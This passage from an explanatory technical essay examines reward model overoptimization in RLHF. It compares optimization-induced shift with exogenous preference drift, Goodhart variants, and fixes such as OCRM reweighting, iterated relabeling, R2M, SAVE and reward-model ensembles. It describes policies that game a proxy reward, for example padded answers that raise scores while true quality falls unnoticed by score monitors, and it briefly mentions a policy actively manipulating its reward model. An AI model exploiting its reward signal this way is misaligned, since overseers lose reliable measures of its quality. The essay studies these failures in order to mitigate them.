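Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(e)) = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8

This share is never negative, so they conclude that something else must cause the decline. They attribute it mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

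The design is well suited to isolating the effect of optimization because the gold model never changes, so preferences can't drift, and the prompts come from the same source throughout. But the gold model stands in for human labelers, and Gao and colleagues warn that its errors may be correlated with the proxies' errors. They also warn that the setup leaves out any gap between what labelers choose and what they want.

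Coste, Anwar and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) described the earlier study as the only systematic one of overoptimization at the time. They reproduced its main pattern with openly available models, and the pattern persisted when they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues still treat the earlier study as the founding result, but note that it didn't establish how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M.

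The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward was roughly a constant plus a multiple of √(log M). That curve explained 97–99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95–96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the evidence that the peak grows very slowly is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

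Their theory also sets a limit on the gain in true reward. If true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no policy within a KL divergence of K can gain more than

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The bell-curve example had a KL divergence of 2.5 and σ = 1, so the limit is 2.24, and the policy gained 2. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only 38%, from 3.9 to 5.4.

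### Comparing the two kinds of shift

A company's reward model can face exogenous drift and optimization-induced shift at the same time, but they have different properties.

| | Exogenous drift | Optimization-induced shift |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | No general link to the model's errors | Towards high scores, and so usually towards overrated responses |
| Pace | Depends on events in the world | Depends on how hard the developer optimizes |
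| Density ratio of old and new inputs | Unknown, so the developer has to estimate it | Computable from the two policies |
| Average score | May rise, fall or stay the same | Rises, even if true reward falls |
| Effect of stopping optimization | None | Prevents further shift |

Optimization can move the responses quickly. Picking the best of 1,000 responses produces a KL divergence of 5.9 without any training. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. People's tastes could change just as suddenly, but a developer can't control when they do.

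The density ratio, or importance weight, is easier to obtain when optimization causes the shift than when the world changes. A language model assigns a probability to every response, so the developer can divide the new policy's probability by the old one's instead of estimating the ratio from samples. However, the developer still lacks labels for responses that the old policy almost never produced.

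A monitor that tracks scores, like any monitor without labels, can't detect a change in preferences that leaves the inputs the same. During optimization, the scores change a lot, but the change is weak evidence about quality. In the bell-curve example, a KS test could typically distinguish the old policy's scores from the new one's with 20 responses from each, even though training had improved the policy. In the example with padded answers, moving b from 1 to 0.5 raises the average score from 1.00 to 2.45 while true reward falls from 0.74 to −0.11, so an alarm for falling scores would not go off.

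Stopping optimization prevents further shift but doesn't repair the policy that training has already produced. Going back to the old policy does, since it restores the old distribution of responses. Neither step helps with exogenous drift. After Croatia adopted the euro, a reward model that preferred "19" as the number of euro countries was wrong whichever policy the company used. (Deployment-induced shift differs from both, because it requires people to respond to a released model.)

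### Separating the causes by re-labeling

Suppose a reward model agreed with labelers on 72% of comparisons a year ago and agrees with them on only 52% now. The company has trained its policy further and has also hired new labelers with new instructions. A developer could separate the two causes by keeping the prompts the same and having both groups of labelers judge both old and new responses. The original labelers would follow their original instructions. Invented results might look like this:

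| Agreement with the reward model | Original labelers | New labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of old responses | 72% | 64% |
| Pairs of new responses | 60% | 52% |

Changing the labelers lowers agreement by 8 points for either set of responses, and changing the responses lowers it by 12 points for either group of labelers. Together, the two changes account for the whole 20-point drop. With 1,000 comparisons in each cell, the difference between two cells has a margin of error of about 4 points, so both effects would exceed it.

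If agreement in the last cell were 45%, the separate effects would leave 7 points unexplained, possibly because training has led the policy to write responses that the original labelers liked and the new ones dislike. The margin of error on those 7 points is about 6 points, so the developer would want more comparisons before relying on the estimate.

The test needs further checks. The original labelers may have changed their minds during the year, so the developer should compare their new judgments of old pairs with the ones on record. New responses may also be more alike than old ones, in which case even a perfect reward model would agree with labelers less often. Measuring how often labelers agree with each other on each set of pairs would help detect this.

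The last check is for errors that cancel out when both responses come from the same policy. In the bell-curve example, training raises the average error by 0.5 but doesn't change how true rewards and errors vary around their averages. The reward model therefore ranks two new responses as accurately as it ranked two old ones, and the table would show no effect of optimization. Pairs with one old and one new response would reveal the effect. If the new response leads by 2.5 points in score but only 2 in true reward, the reward model predicts it will win 92% of the time, but it actually wins 88%.

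### Four kinds of Goodhart's law, and whether drift is a fifth

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy when optimization causes that collapse, and distinguishes four kinds.

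**Regressional.** Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise, as in the bell-curve example. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, by using Bayes' rule. These views are compatible because multiplying every score in the example by 0.8 would predict the policy's gain correctly, but the company still wouldn't know which high scores were due to noise.

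In the **extremal** case, selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. This may be because a simple model fitted only the ordinary cases, or because the relationship itself is different there. Wind gauges, for example, may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. The padded answers are another example. Gao and colleagues give a similar one, in which longer answers are better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond some length.

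In the **causal** case, someone acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its link to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speed to choose a site for windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. Similarly, informative answers may tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. A policy that adds length without adding information then raises its score without writing better answers.

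In the **adversarial** case, another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy. In one story, which may not be true, officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Gao and colleagues reserve this category for a policy that actively manipulates its reward model. They thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

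Exogenous drift also makes a measure worse, so it might seem to be a fifth kind. The case for including it is mainly practical. A developer sees the same result, a score that no longer tracks what people want, and would miss a common cause by checking only for the four kinds. Garrabrant originally described "at least" four mechanisms, so the list was not meant to be complete. Drift also resembles the extremal kind, except that the measure is applied to a new period of time rather than a new region of responses.

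The argument against counting drift as a Goodhart effect is stronger. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, optimization has to cause the collapse, and drift needs no optimization. The reward model that preferred "19" would have become wrong with the passage of time even if nobody had trained a policy on its scores. Selecting high scores can move a policy into a new region of responses, but it doesn't cause that kind of change. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) extends the classification to systems with several agents, which still involve optimization. Even deployment-induced shift isn't always a Goodhart effect. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that drivers can make a traffic forecast wrong without anyone trying to manipulate it.

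Drift can still make a Goodhart effect worse, because it adds errors that optimization can select for. In the bell-curve example, the rise in true reward is the covariance of R with R′ divided by b, which is 1/0.5 = 2. Suppose people's preferences change but the reward model does not, and this covariance falls from 1 to 0.75 while the mean and variance of true reward stay the same. Optimization still raises the average score by 2.5, but it now raises true reward by only 1.5.

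| Average error | No optimization | Optimization with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drift | 0 | 0.5 |
| After the drift | 0 | 1.0 |

Without optimization, the drift makes individual scores less accurate but leaves the average error at zero, because the model overrates some responses and underrates others, and these errors cancel out. Optimization makes the overrated responses more likely, so the same drift doubles the average error in the scores of the optimized policy's responses.

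## What reweighting and retraining achieve for reward models

Optimization moves a policy towards responses that its reward model overrates, so the reward model has to become more accurate on those responses. A developer can reweight the old comparisons to resemble the new responses, pay people for new comparisons, or let the reward model adapt without new labels. Paying for new comparisons costs the most, but it is the only option that adds information about what people want.

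### Reweighting the old comparisons

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats overoptimization as covariate shift under misspecification. A reward model can't match human preferences everywhere, so the model that best fits the old policy's responses usually isn't the one that best fits the new policy's. The straight line fitted to y = x² had the same problem, and more data from the old distribution doesn't solve it. The paper proposes off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM), which uses importance weighting.

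Suppose a policy π writes two responses to prompt x, and a labeler prefers a to b. The probability of this comparison is

P(x) · π(a|x) · π(b|x) · P(a beats b|x)

Dividing by the same expression for the old policy π₀ gives the importance weight:

w = [π(a|x) · π(b|x)] / [π₀(a|x) · π₀(b|x)]

The probability of the prompt and P(a beats b|x), the only factor that describes human judgment, both cancel, so the developer can calculate the weight from the two policies alone. But P(a beats b|x) cancels only if people's preferences have not changed. If the probability that people choose a over b has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4, the correct weight includes an extra factor of 0.5, which the developer can learn only from new labels. OCRM therefore can't correct a reward model that still scores "19" above the correct number of euro countries.

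Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too long, so the researchers retrained it after every 100,000 training samples. Each time, they continued training the policy from where it was. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of from π₀, and restarted the value function, a network that predicts the policy's expected reward, from scratch.

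The experiments tested OCRM on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot answers. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled 278,496 pairs of responses. It later judged the results by win rate, the share of prompts for which it scored the policy's response above a reference response. The baseline was standard reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model, using proximal policy optimization (PPO) or, for the largest model, a variant called GRPO.

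| Policy and task | Baseline | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The top row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points. Every other row comes from a single run. The gains on summaries are large compared with that variation, but the gains on chatbot answers are not. In another single run with Pythia 1B, the win rate on summaries rose from 71.7% after three rounds to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five. Three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for the baseline, so the method adds little time for the improvement it brings.

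### How much the weights contribute

These results show that the whole procedure works in this setting, but not that importance weighting is the reason. Full importance weights would be unusable here. In the bell-curve example, the logarithm of a response's weight has a variance of 1.25/0.5² = 5, so for a pair of responses the variance is 10. When log weights follow a bell curve with variance v, the effective sample size is

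n_eff = n · exp(−v)

With v = 10, the 278,496 comparisons would count as only 13, even though the new policy's KL divergence from the old one is 2.5. The language models in the experiments reached KL divergences in the tens.

The researchers therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. If the new policy is e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times as likely as the old one to write a pair, that pair's weight becomes e^0.05, or about 1.05. They also capped the ratio at 10 by comparing the new policy with a mixture of 90% old policy and 10% new. Since 10^0.001 is about 1.002, no comparison could gain more than about 0.2% in weight. A pair that has become e⁵⁰ times less likely still keeps 95% of its weight, and it would have to become about e⁶⁹³ times less likely to lose half.

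The researchers suggest that this exponent roughly averages the probability ratio over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a 106-token chatbot answer. But that average would need a larger exponent. For a pair of answers with 212 tokens in total, it would be 1/212, or about 0.005, five times the value they used.

Larger exponents didn't help consistently. With Pythia 1B and two rounds, the win rate was 74.3% with an exponent of 0.001 and no cap, 70.0% with 0.003, 74.3% with 0.01 and 72.2% with 0.03. PPO scored 64.4% in the same comparison. If the weights produced most of the gain, changing their strength thirtyfold should probably have had a clearer effect. However, each setting had only one run, and stronger weights also add noise.

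An ablation, which tests parts of a method separately, gives more direct evidence. It also used Pythia 1B on summaries, with one run per row.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, restarting the value function | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 7.9 of the 12.1 points that OCRM gained over three rounds. The new reference lets the policy move further from π₀. A weaker KL penalty also allows this, and it improved PPO but never matched OCRM.

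The remaining 4.2 points may come from the retrained reward models, but the experiments don't include a reward model retrained on the same data with every weight equal to 1, so they can't separate the effect of weighting from the effect of retraining. Retraining could help even without weighting, because the new model's errors may differ from those the policy has already learned to exploit. With weights this close to 1, that explanation is at least as plausible as importance weighting.

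The best evidence for the theory comes from a small artificial example with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units. With full importance weights, the policy came close to the best possible reward in three rounds, while standard training improved at first and then got worse. This shows that reweighting can correct a simple reward model when the old and new policies overlap enough, but with a language policy the overlap soon becomes too small.

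### Collecting new comparisons

The alternative is to label the new policy's responses, train a new reward model and optimize again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this process, known as iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. Most settings had eight runs.

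A developer who repeats the process has to decide what to keep from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues compared these options:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The latest round's, all rounds', or a fixed number sampled from all rounds |
| Which reward to optimize | The latest model's score, the average or the lowest of all models' scores, or the score of one model with averaged parameters |
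| Where the policy starts | The original policy, the latest policy, or a point between earlier ones |

In the first round, the gold reward fell sharply once the KL divergence passed about 200, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original policy kept a positive gold reward even at high KL divergence, whichever comparisons their reward models used. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores shrank from round to round, but some overoptimization remained in every setting.

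Training on all the comparisons worked best. By the fourth round, this gave the reward model 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so part of the gain may come from having more data, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Training on only the latest comparisons is a cleaner test because it used 1,000 in every round. It also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, which is good evidence that labels on the policy's current responses help even without more data.

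Most settings improved little after the third round, but one further round is weak evidence of a plateau. Any plateau could also be specific to these small reward models. The larger reward models did better throughout.

Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice because it discards whatever the previous policy learned to exploit, but it also discards real improvements, which each round has to relearn. When the policy continued from its latest version, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then its responses had also become less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to select from. Starting from a point between earlier policies gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most didn't recover.

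This seems to conflict with OCRM, where the policy continued from its latest version and kept improving for five rounds. The difference probably depends on the policy's condition at the end of each round. Wolf and colleagues used a very weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001, and let the policy train past the point of collapse. OCRM used a coefficient of 0.05 in most runs with Pythia models, though the scores were on different scales, so the coefficients aren't strictly comparable. A policy can be a good starting point for the next round only if training stops before its true reward collapses.

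More rounds of retraining may not lead to a stable reward model. Wolf and colleagues point out that this process fits the theory of performative prediction, but that a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy. This violates the sensitivity condition in the theory's convergence theorem.

Keeping all the comparisons is also safe only while people's preferences stay the same. By the fourth round, three-quarters of the comparisons came from earlier rounds. If a company had changed its instructions to labelers just before that round, the older comparisons could outweigh the new ones. Discounting old labels, as NS-DPO does, would reduce that problem but lose some of the benefit of having more data. The gold model's preferences were fixed, so the experiment can't show how much discounting would be best.

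### How developers refresh reward models

Developers repeat the process in practice. Wolf and colleagues credit its first use to Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant. Anthropic's researchers wanted to fix reward models that had been trained on too few high-scoring responses, and they restarted the policy from the same fine-tuned model each time. According to the OCRM researchers, Meta used several rounds of selecting high-scoring responses, fine-tuning and DPO to develop Llama 3.

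These accounts describe rounds of training but don't include how many weeks or months a reward model stayed in use. They are evidence that developers refresh reward models as policies change, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone retrains one because preferences have changed while the policy has stayed the same.

### Adapting without new human labels

Several methods promise to keep a reward model current without new human labels. They differ in what they use as a substitute.

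*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) addresses exogenous covariate shift, such as when an English-trained assistant launches in Vietnam. Its method, DIAL, uses labeled comparisons from the old domain and unlabeled text from the new one. One part of the model learns to tell the two domains apart, while the rest learns internal representations in which they look alike. A reward model that scores English answers accurately from those representations should also work on Vietnamese ones.

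Wu and Choudhury justify this with a limit on the error in the new domain:

error(new) ≤ error(old) + (K/2) · W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the domains, and K limits how fast the reward model's score can change between similar texts. The bound assumes that the same true reward applies in both domains. DIAL can therefore help a reward model score text in a new language, but it can't detect whether speakers of that language have different preferences.

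Their main test makes this assumption. They machine-translated Reddit questions and answers into Korean, Thai and Chinese and kept the original labels. DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%, about the same as a reward model trained on labeled comparisons in the new languages. But the labels recorded Reddit users' choices, so the test did not measure whether Korean speakers would choose the same answers.

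New labels helped much more when the task changed. Wu and Choudhury trained a scorer on short fragments of argument and tested it on full student essays. DIAL raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.508 to 0.556, only about a seventh of the way to the 0.855 reached by training on labeled essays.

The next two methods adapt to the policy during training and get their labels from the reward model itself. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, in which the reward model also receives the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes a response. After each policy update, R2M trains the last part of the reward model on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treating them as a winner and a loser. A second term in the loss widens the differences between scores.

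With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, from 28.4% to 34.5%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered it to 25.4%, so the hidden states contain useful information. Training on self-made labels without hidden states gave 31.0%. On summaries, that simpler version scored 66.9%, compared with 75.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 81.6% for full R2M, so self-made labels can do harm on their own.

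Huang and colleagues also report that R2M gave the policy's responses higher scores than the original reward model did, and interpret this as a sign of reliable rewards. But overoptimization can also raise scores. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is better evidence, and it rose from 72.3% to 78.6% for the Llama 3 policy. However, those comparisons came from UltraFeedback, which uses labels from AI feedback rather than human choices.

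*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SAVE, which first predicts the average score that the policy's responses to a prompt will receive. It treats responses well above that average as good and those well below it as bad, and leaves out the rest. The top response is therefore not always treated as good, or the bottom one as bad. As training proceeds, SAVE accepts smaller differences from the average.

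The following table shows the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks when the policy was Qwen3 4B.

| Training of the reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 76.0% |
| More training on existing comparisons | 76.4% |
| Highest against lowest score | 76.1% |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 77.3% |

SAVE gained 1.3 points in total, but 0.8 of those disappeared when the policy stopped changing. This modestly supports the idea that the current policy's responses are informative even without new labels. Simply pairing the highest and lowest scores, as R2M does, gained almost nothing. In the same paper's tests, R2M raised this policy's length-adjusted win rate by only 0.3 points over ordinary training, far less than Huang and colleagues found with Llama 3. The setups differ, but this suggests R2M's large gains may not carry over to other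 models.

Wang and colleagues say that SAVE consistently improves the policy too, but the smaller Qwen2.5 policy's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 24.4% to 21.6% when SAVE trained the reward model and policy together. It rose to 27.7% when they used the finished reward model to train a fresh policy.

Neither R2M nor SAVE adds new information about human judgment. Both calculate their labels from the reward model's existing scores, and the hidden states are another representation of the same text. Such methods can make a reward model apply what it has already learned more consistently, as these gains suggest, but they can't correct an error that the model makes with confidence. In the earlier example, padded answers had a score of 4 and a true reward of −4. R2M would pick them as winners and SAVE would count them as good, so further training would reinforce the mistake.

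| Method | Responses used for training | Source of the labels | New human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCRM | Old policy's | Old comparisons, reweighted | None |
| Repeated collection | Current policy's | People, or a gold model in experiments | Yes, if people give the labels |
| DIAL | Old domain's, plus unlabeled text from the new one | Old comparisons | None |
| R2M | Current policy's | The reward model's own scores | None |
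| SAVE | Current policy's | The reward model's own scores | None |

### Ensembles and alarms

Developers who can't label every new response may be able to detect when a reward model becomes unreliable by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. Similar disagreement methods detected harmful shifts in photographs and medical data. Developers can use the disagreement as a warning, or make training more cautious by optimizing the lowest score instead of the average.

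Suppose that three of four reward models score a padded answer at 4 and the fourth scores it at −4, while all four score a good answer at 2. The average score is 2 for both answers, so it doesn't separate them. The lowest score is −4 for the padded answer and 2 for the good one, so a policy trained on the lowest score would avoid padding. But if all four models score the padded answer at 4, the lowest score is also 4, and the models don't disagree in a way that would reveal the error. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some errors, including outdated facts. If the comparisons were made before Croatia adopted the euro in 2023, all four models would still favor "19" as the number of eurozone countries.

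Wolf and colleagues tested ensembles made from the reward models of successive rounds. With 70 million parameters per model, averaging their scores had no significant advantage over using the latest model alone. With 160 million, averaging and taking the lowest score both improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to the performance of one model trained on all the comparisons. So ensembles can help if their members are good enough, but training one model on all the data is simpler and did at least as well. An ensemble also takes more memory and computation because every member has to run on every response.

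Developers already calculate the KL divergence during training, so using it as an alarm takes less extra work. But no single limit suits every reward model. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, a limit of 200 would have prevented the collapse in the first round, but later reward models remained useful beyond it.

They also used maximum mean discrepancy to compare the distribution of the reward model's scores with that of the gold scores, after putting both on the same scale. The discrepancy rose again at high KL divergence in every round, most steeply in the first, and revealed problems that the average scores did not show. But this measure ignores which response received which score, so a reward model that ranked every response in reverse could have a discrepancy of zero if the scores were symmetric around their average. It also requires a gold score for each response, which is unavailable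 when the standard is human judgment.

Asking people directly avoids these problems. The developer could show labelers 400 pairs, each with one response from the current policy and one from the previous one. The share of choices that favour the current policy would have a margin of error of about 5 points. If only 42% of choices favoured it, training would have made the responses worse by the labelers' present standards, regardless of the reward model's scores. This comparison uses fewer labels than one of Wolf and colleagues' rounds, and it doesn't depend on the reward models having different errors.

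### What gold rewards leave out

A gold model makes experiments affordable, but its labels are less noisy than human ones. In the OCRM experiments, the response with the higher gold score always won, however small the difference. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which is the rate that would be expected if each independently picked the better response 84% of the time. Noise at that rate reduces the average difference between two responses to 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 of its true size. Estimating a preference with the same precision then takes about 1/0.68², or 2.2 times, as many comparisons. Real reward models may therefore need more data per round than these experiments suggest.

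A higher score from a gold model also may not mean that people prefer the output. In one sample from the OCRM experiments, a Reddit user feared that the family dog would die after eating chocolate. The reference summary mentioned this fear and had a gold score of −12.7. The OCRM policy's summary left it out, mentioned a wrecked bedroom instead, and scored −7.1. This counts as a win for the OCRM policy, but readers might well prefer the reference.

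The researchers repeated the summary experiment with GPT 4.1 nano, a small OpenAI language model, in place of the gold model. The win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% after three rounds, so the gain doesn't depend on one gold model. But GPT 4.1 nano both labeled the training data and judged the results, so this test again measured how well a policy learned to produce summaries that a model rates highly.

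The largest omission from these experiments is changing human preferences, because a gold model's scoring stays fixed. Repeated rounds of human labeling could change P(Y|X) as well as P(X), since labelers may revise their criteria and the company may replace some labelers. The experiments therefore show only how well retraining corrects the shift caused by optimization. Including the same pairs in every round of human labeling would show how far preferences had moved between rounds.
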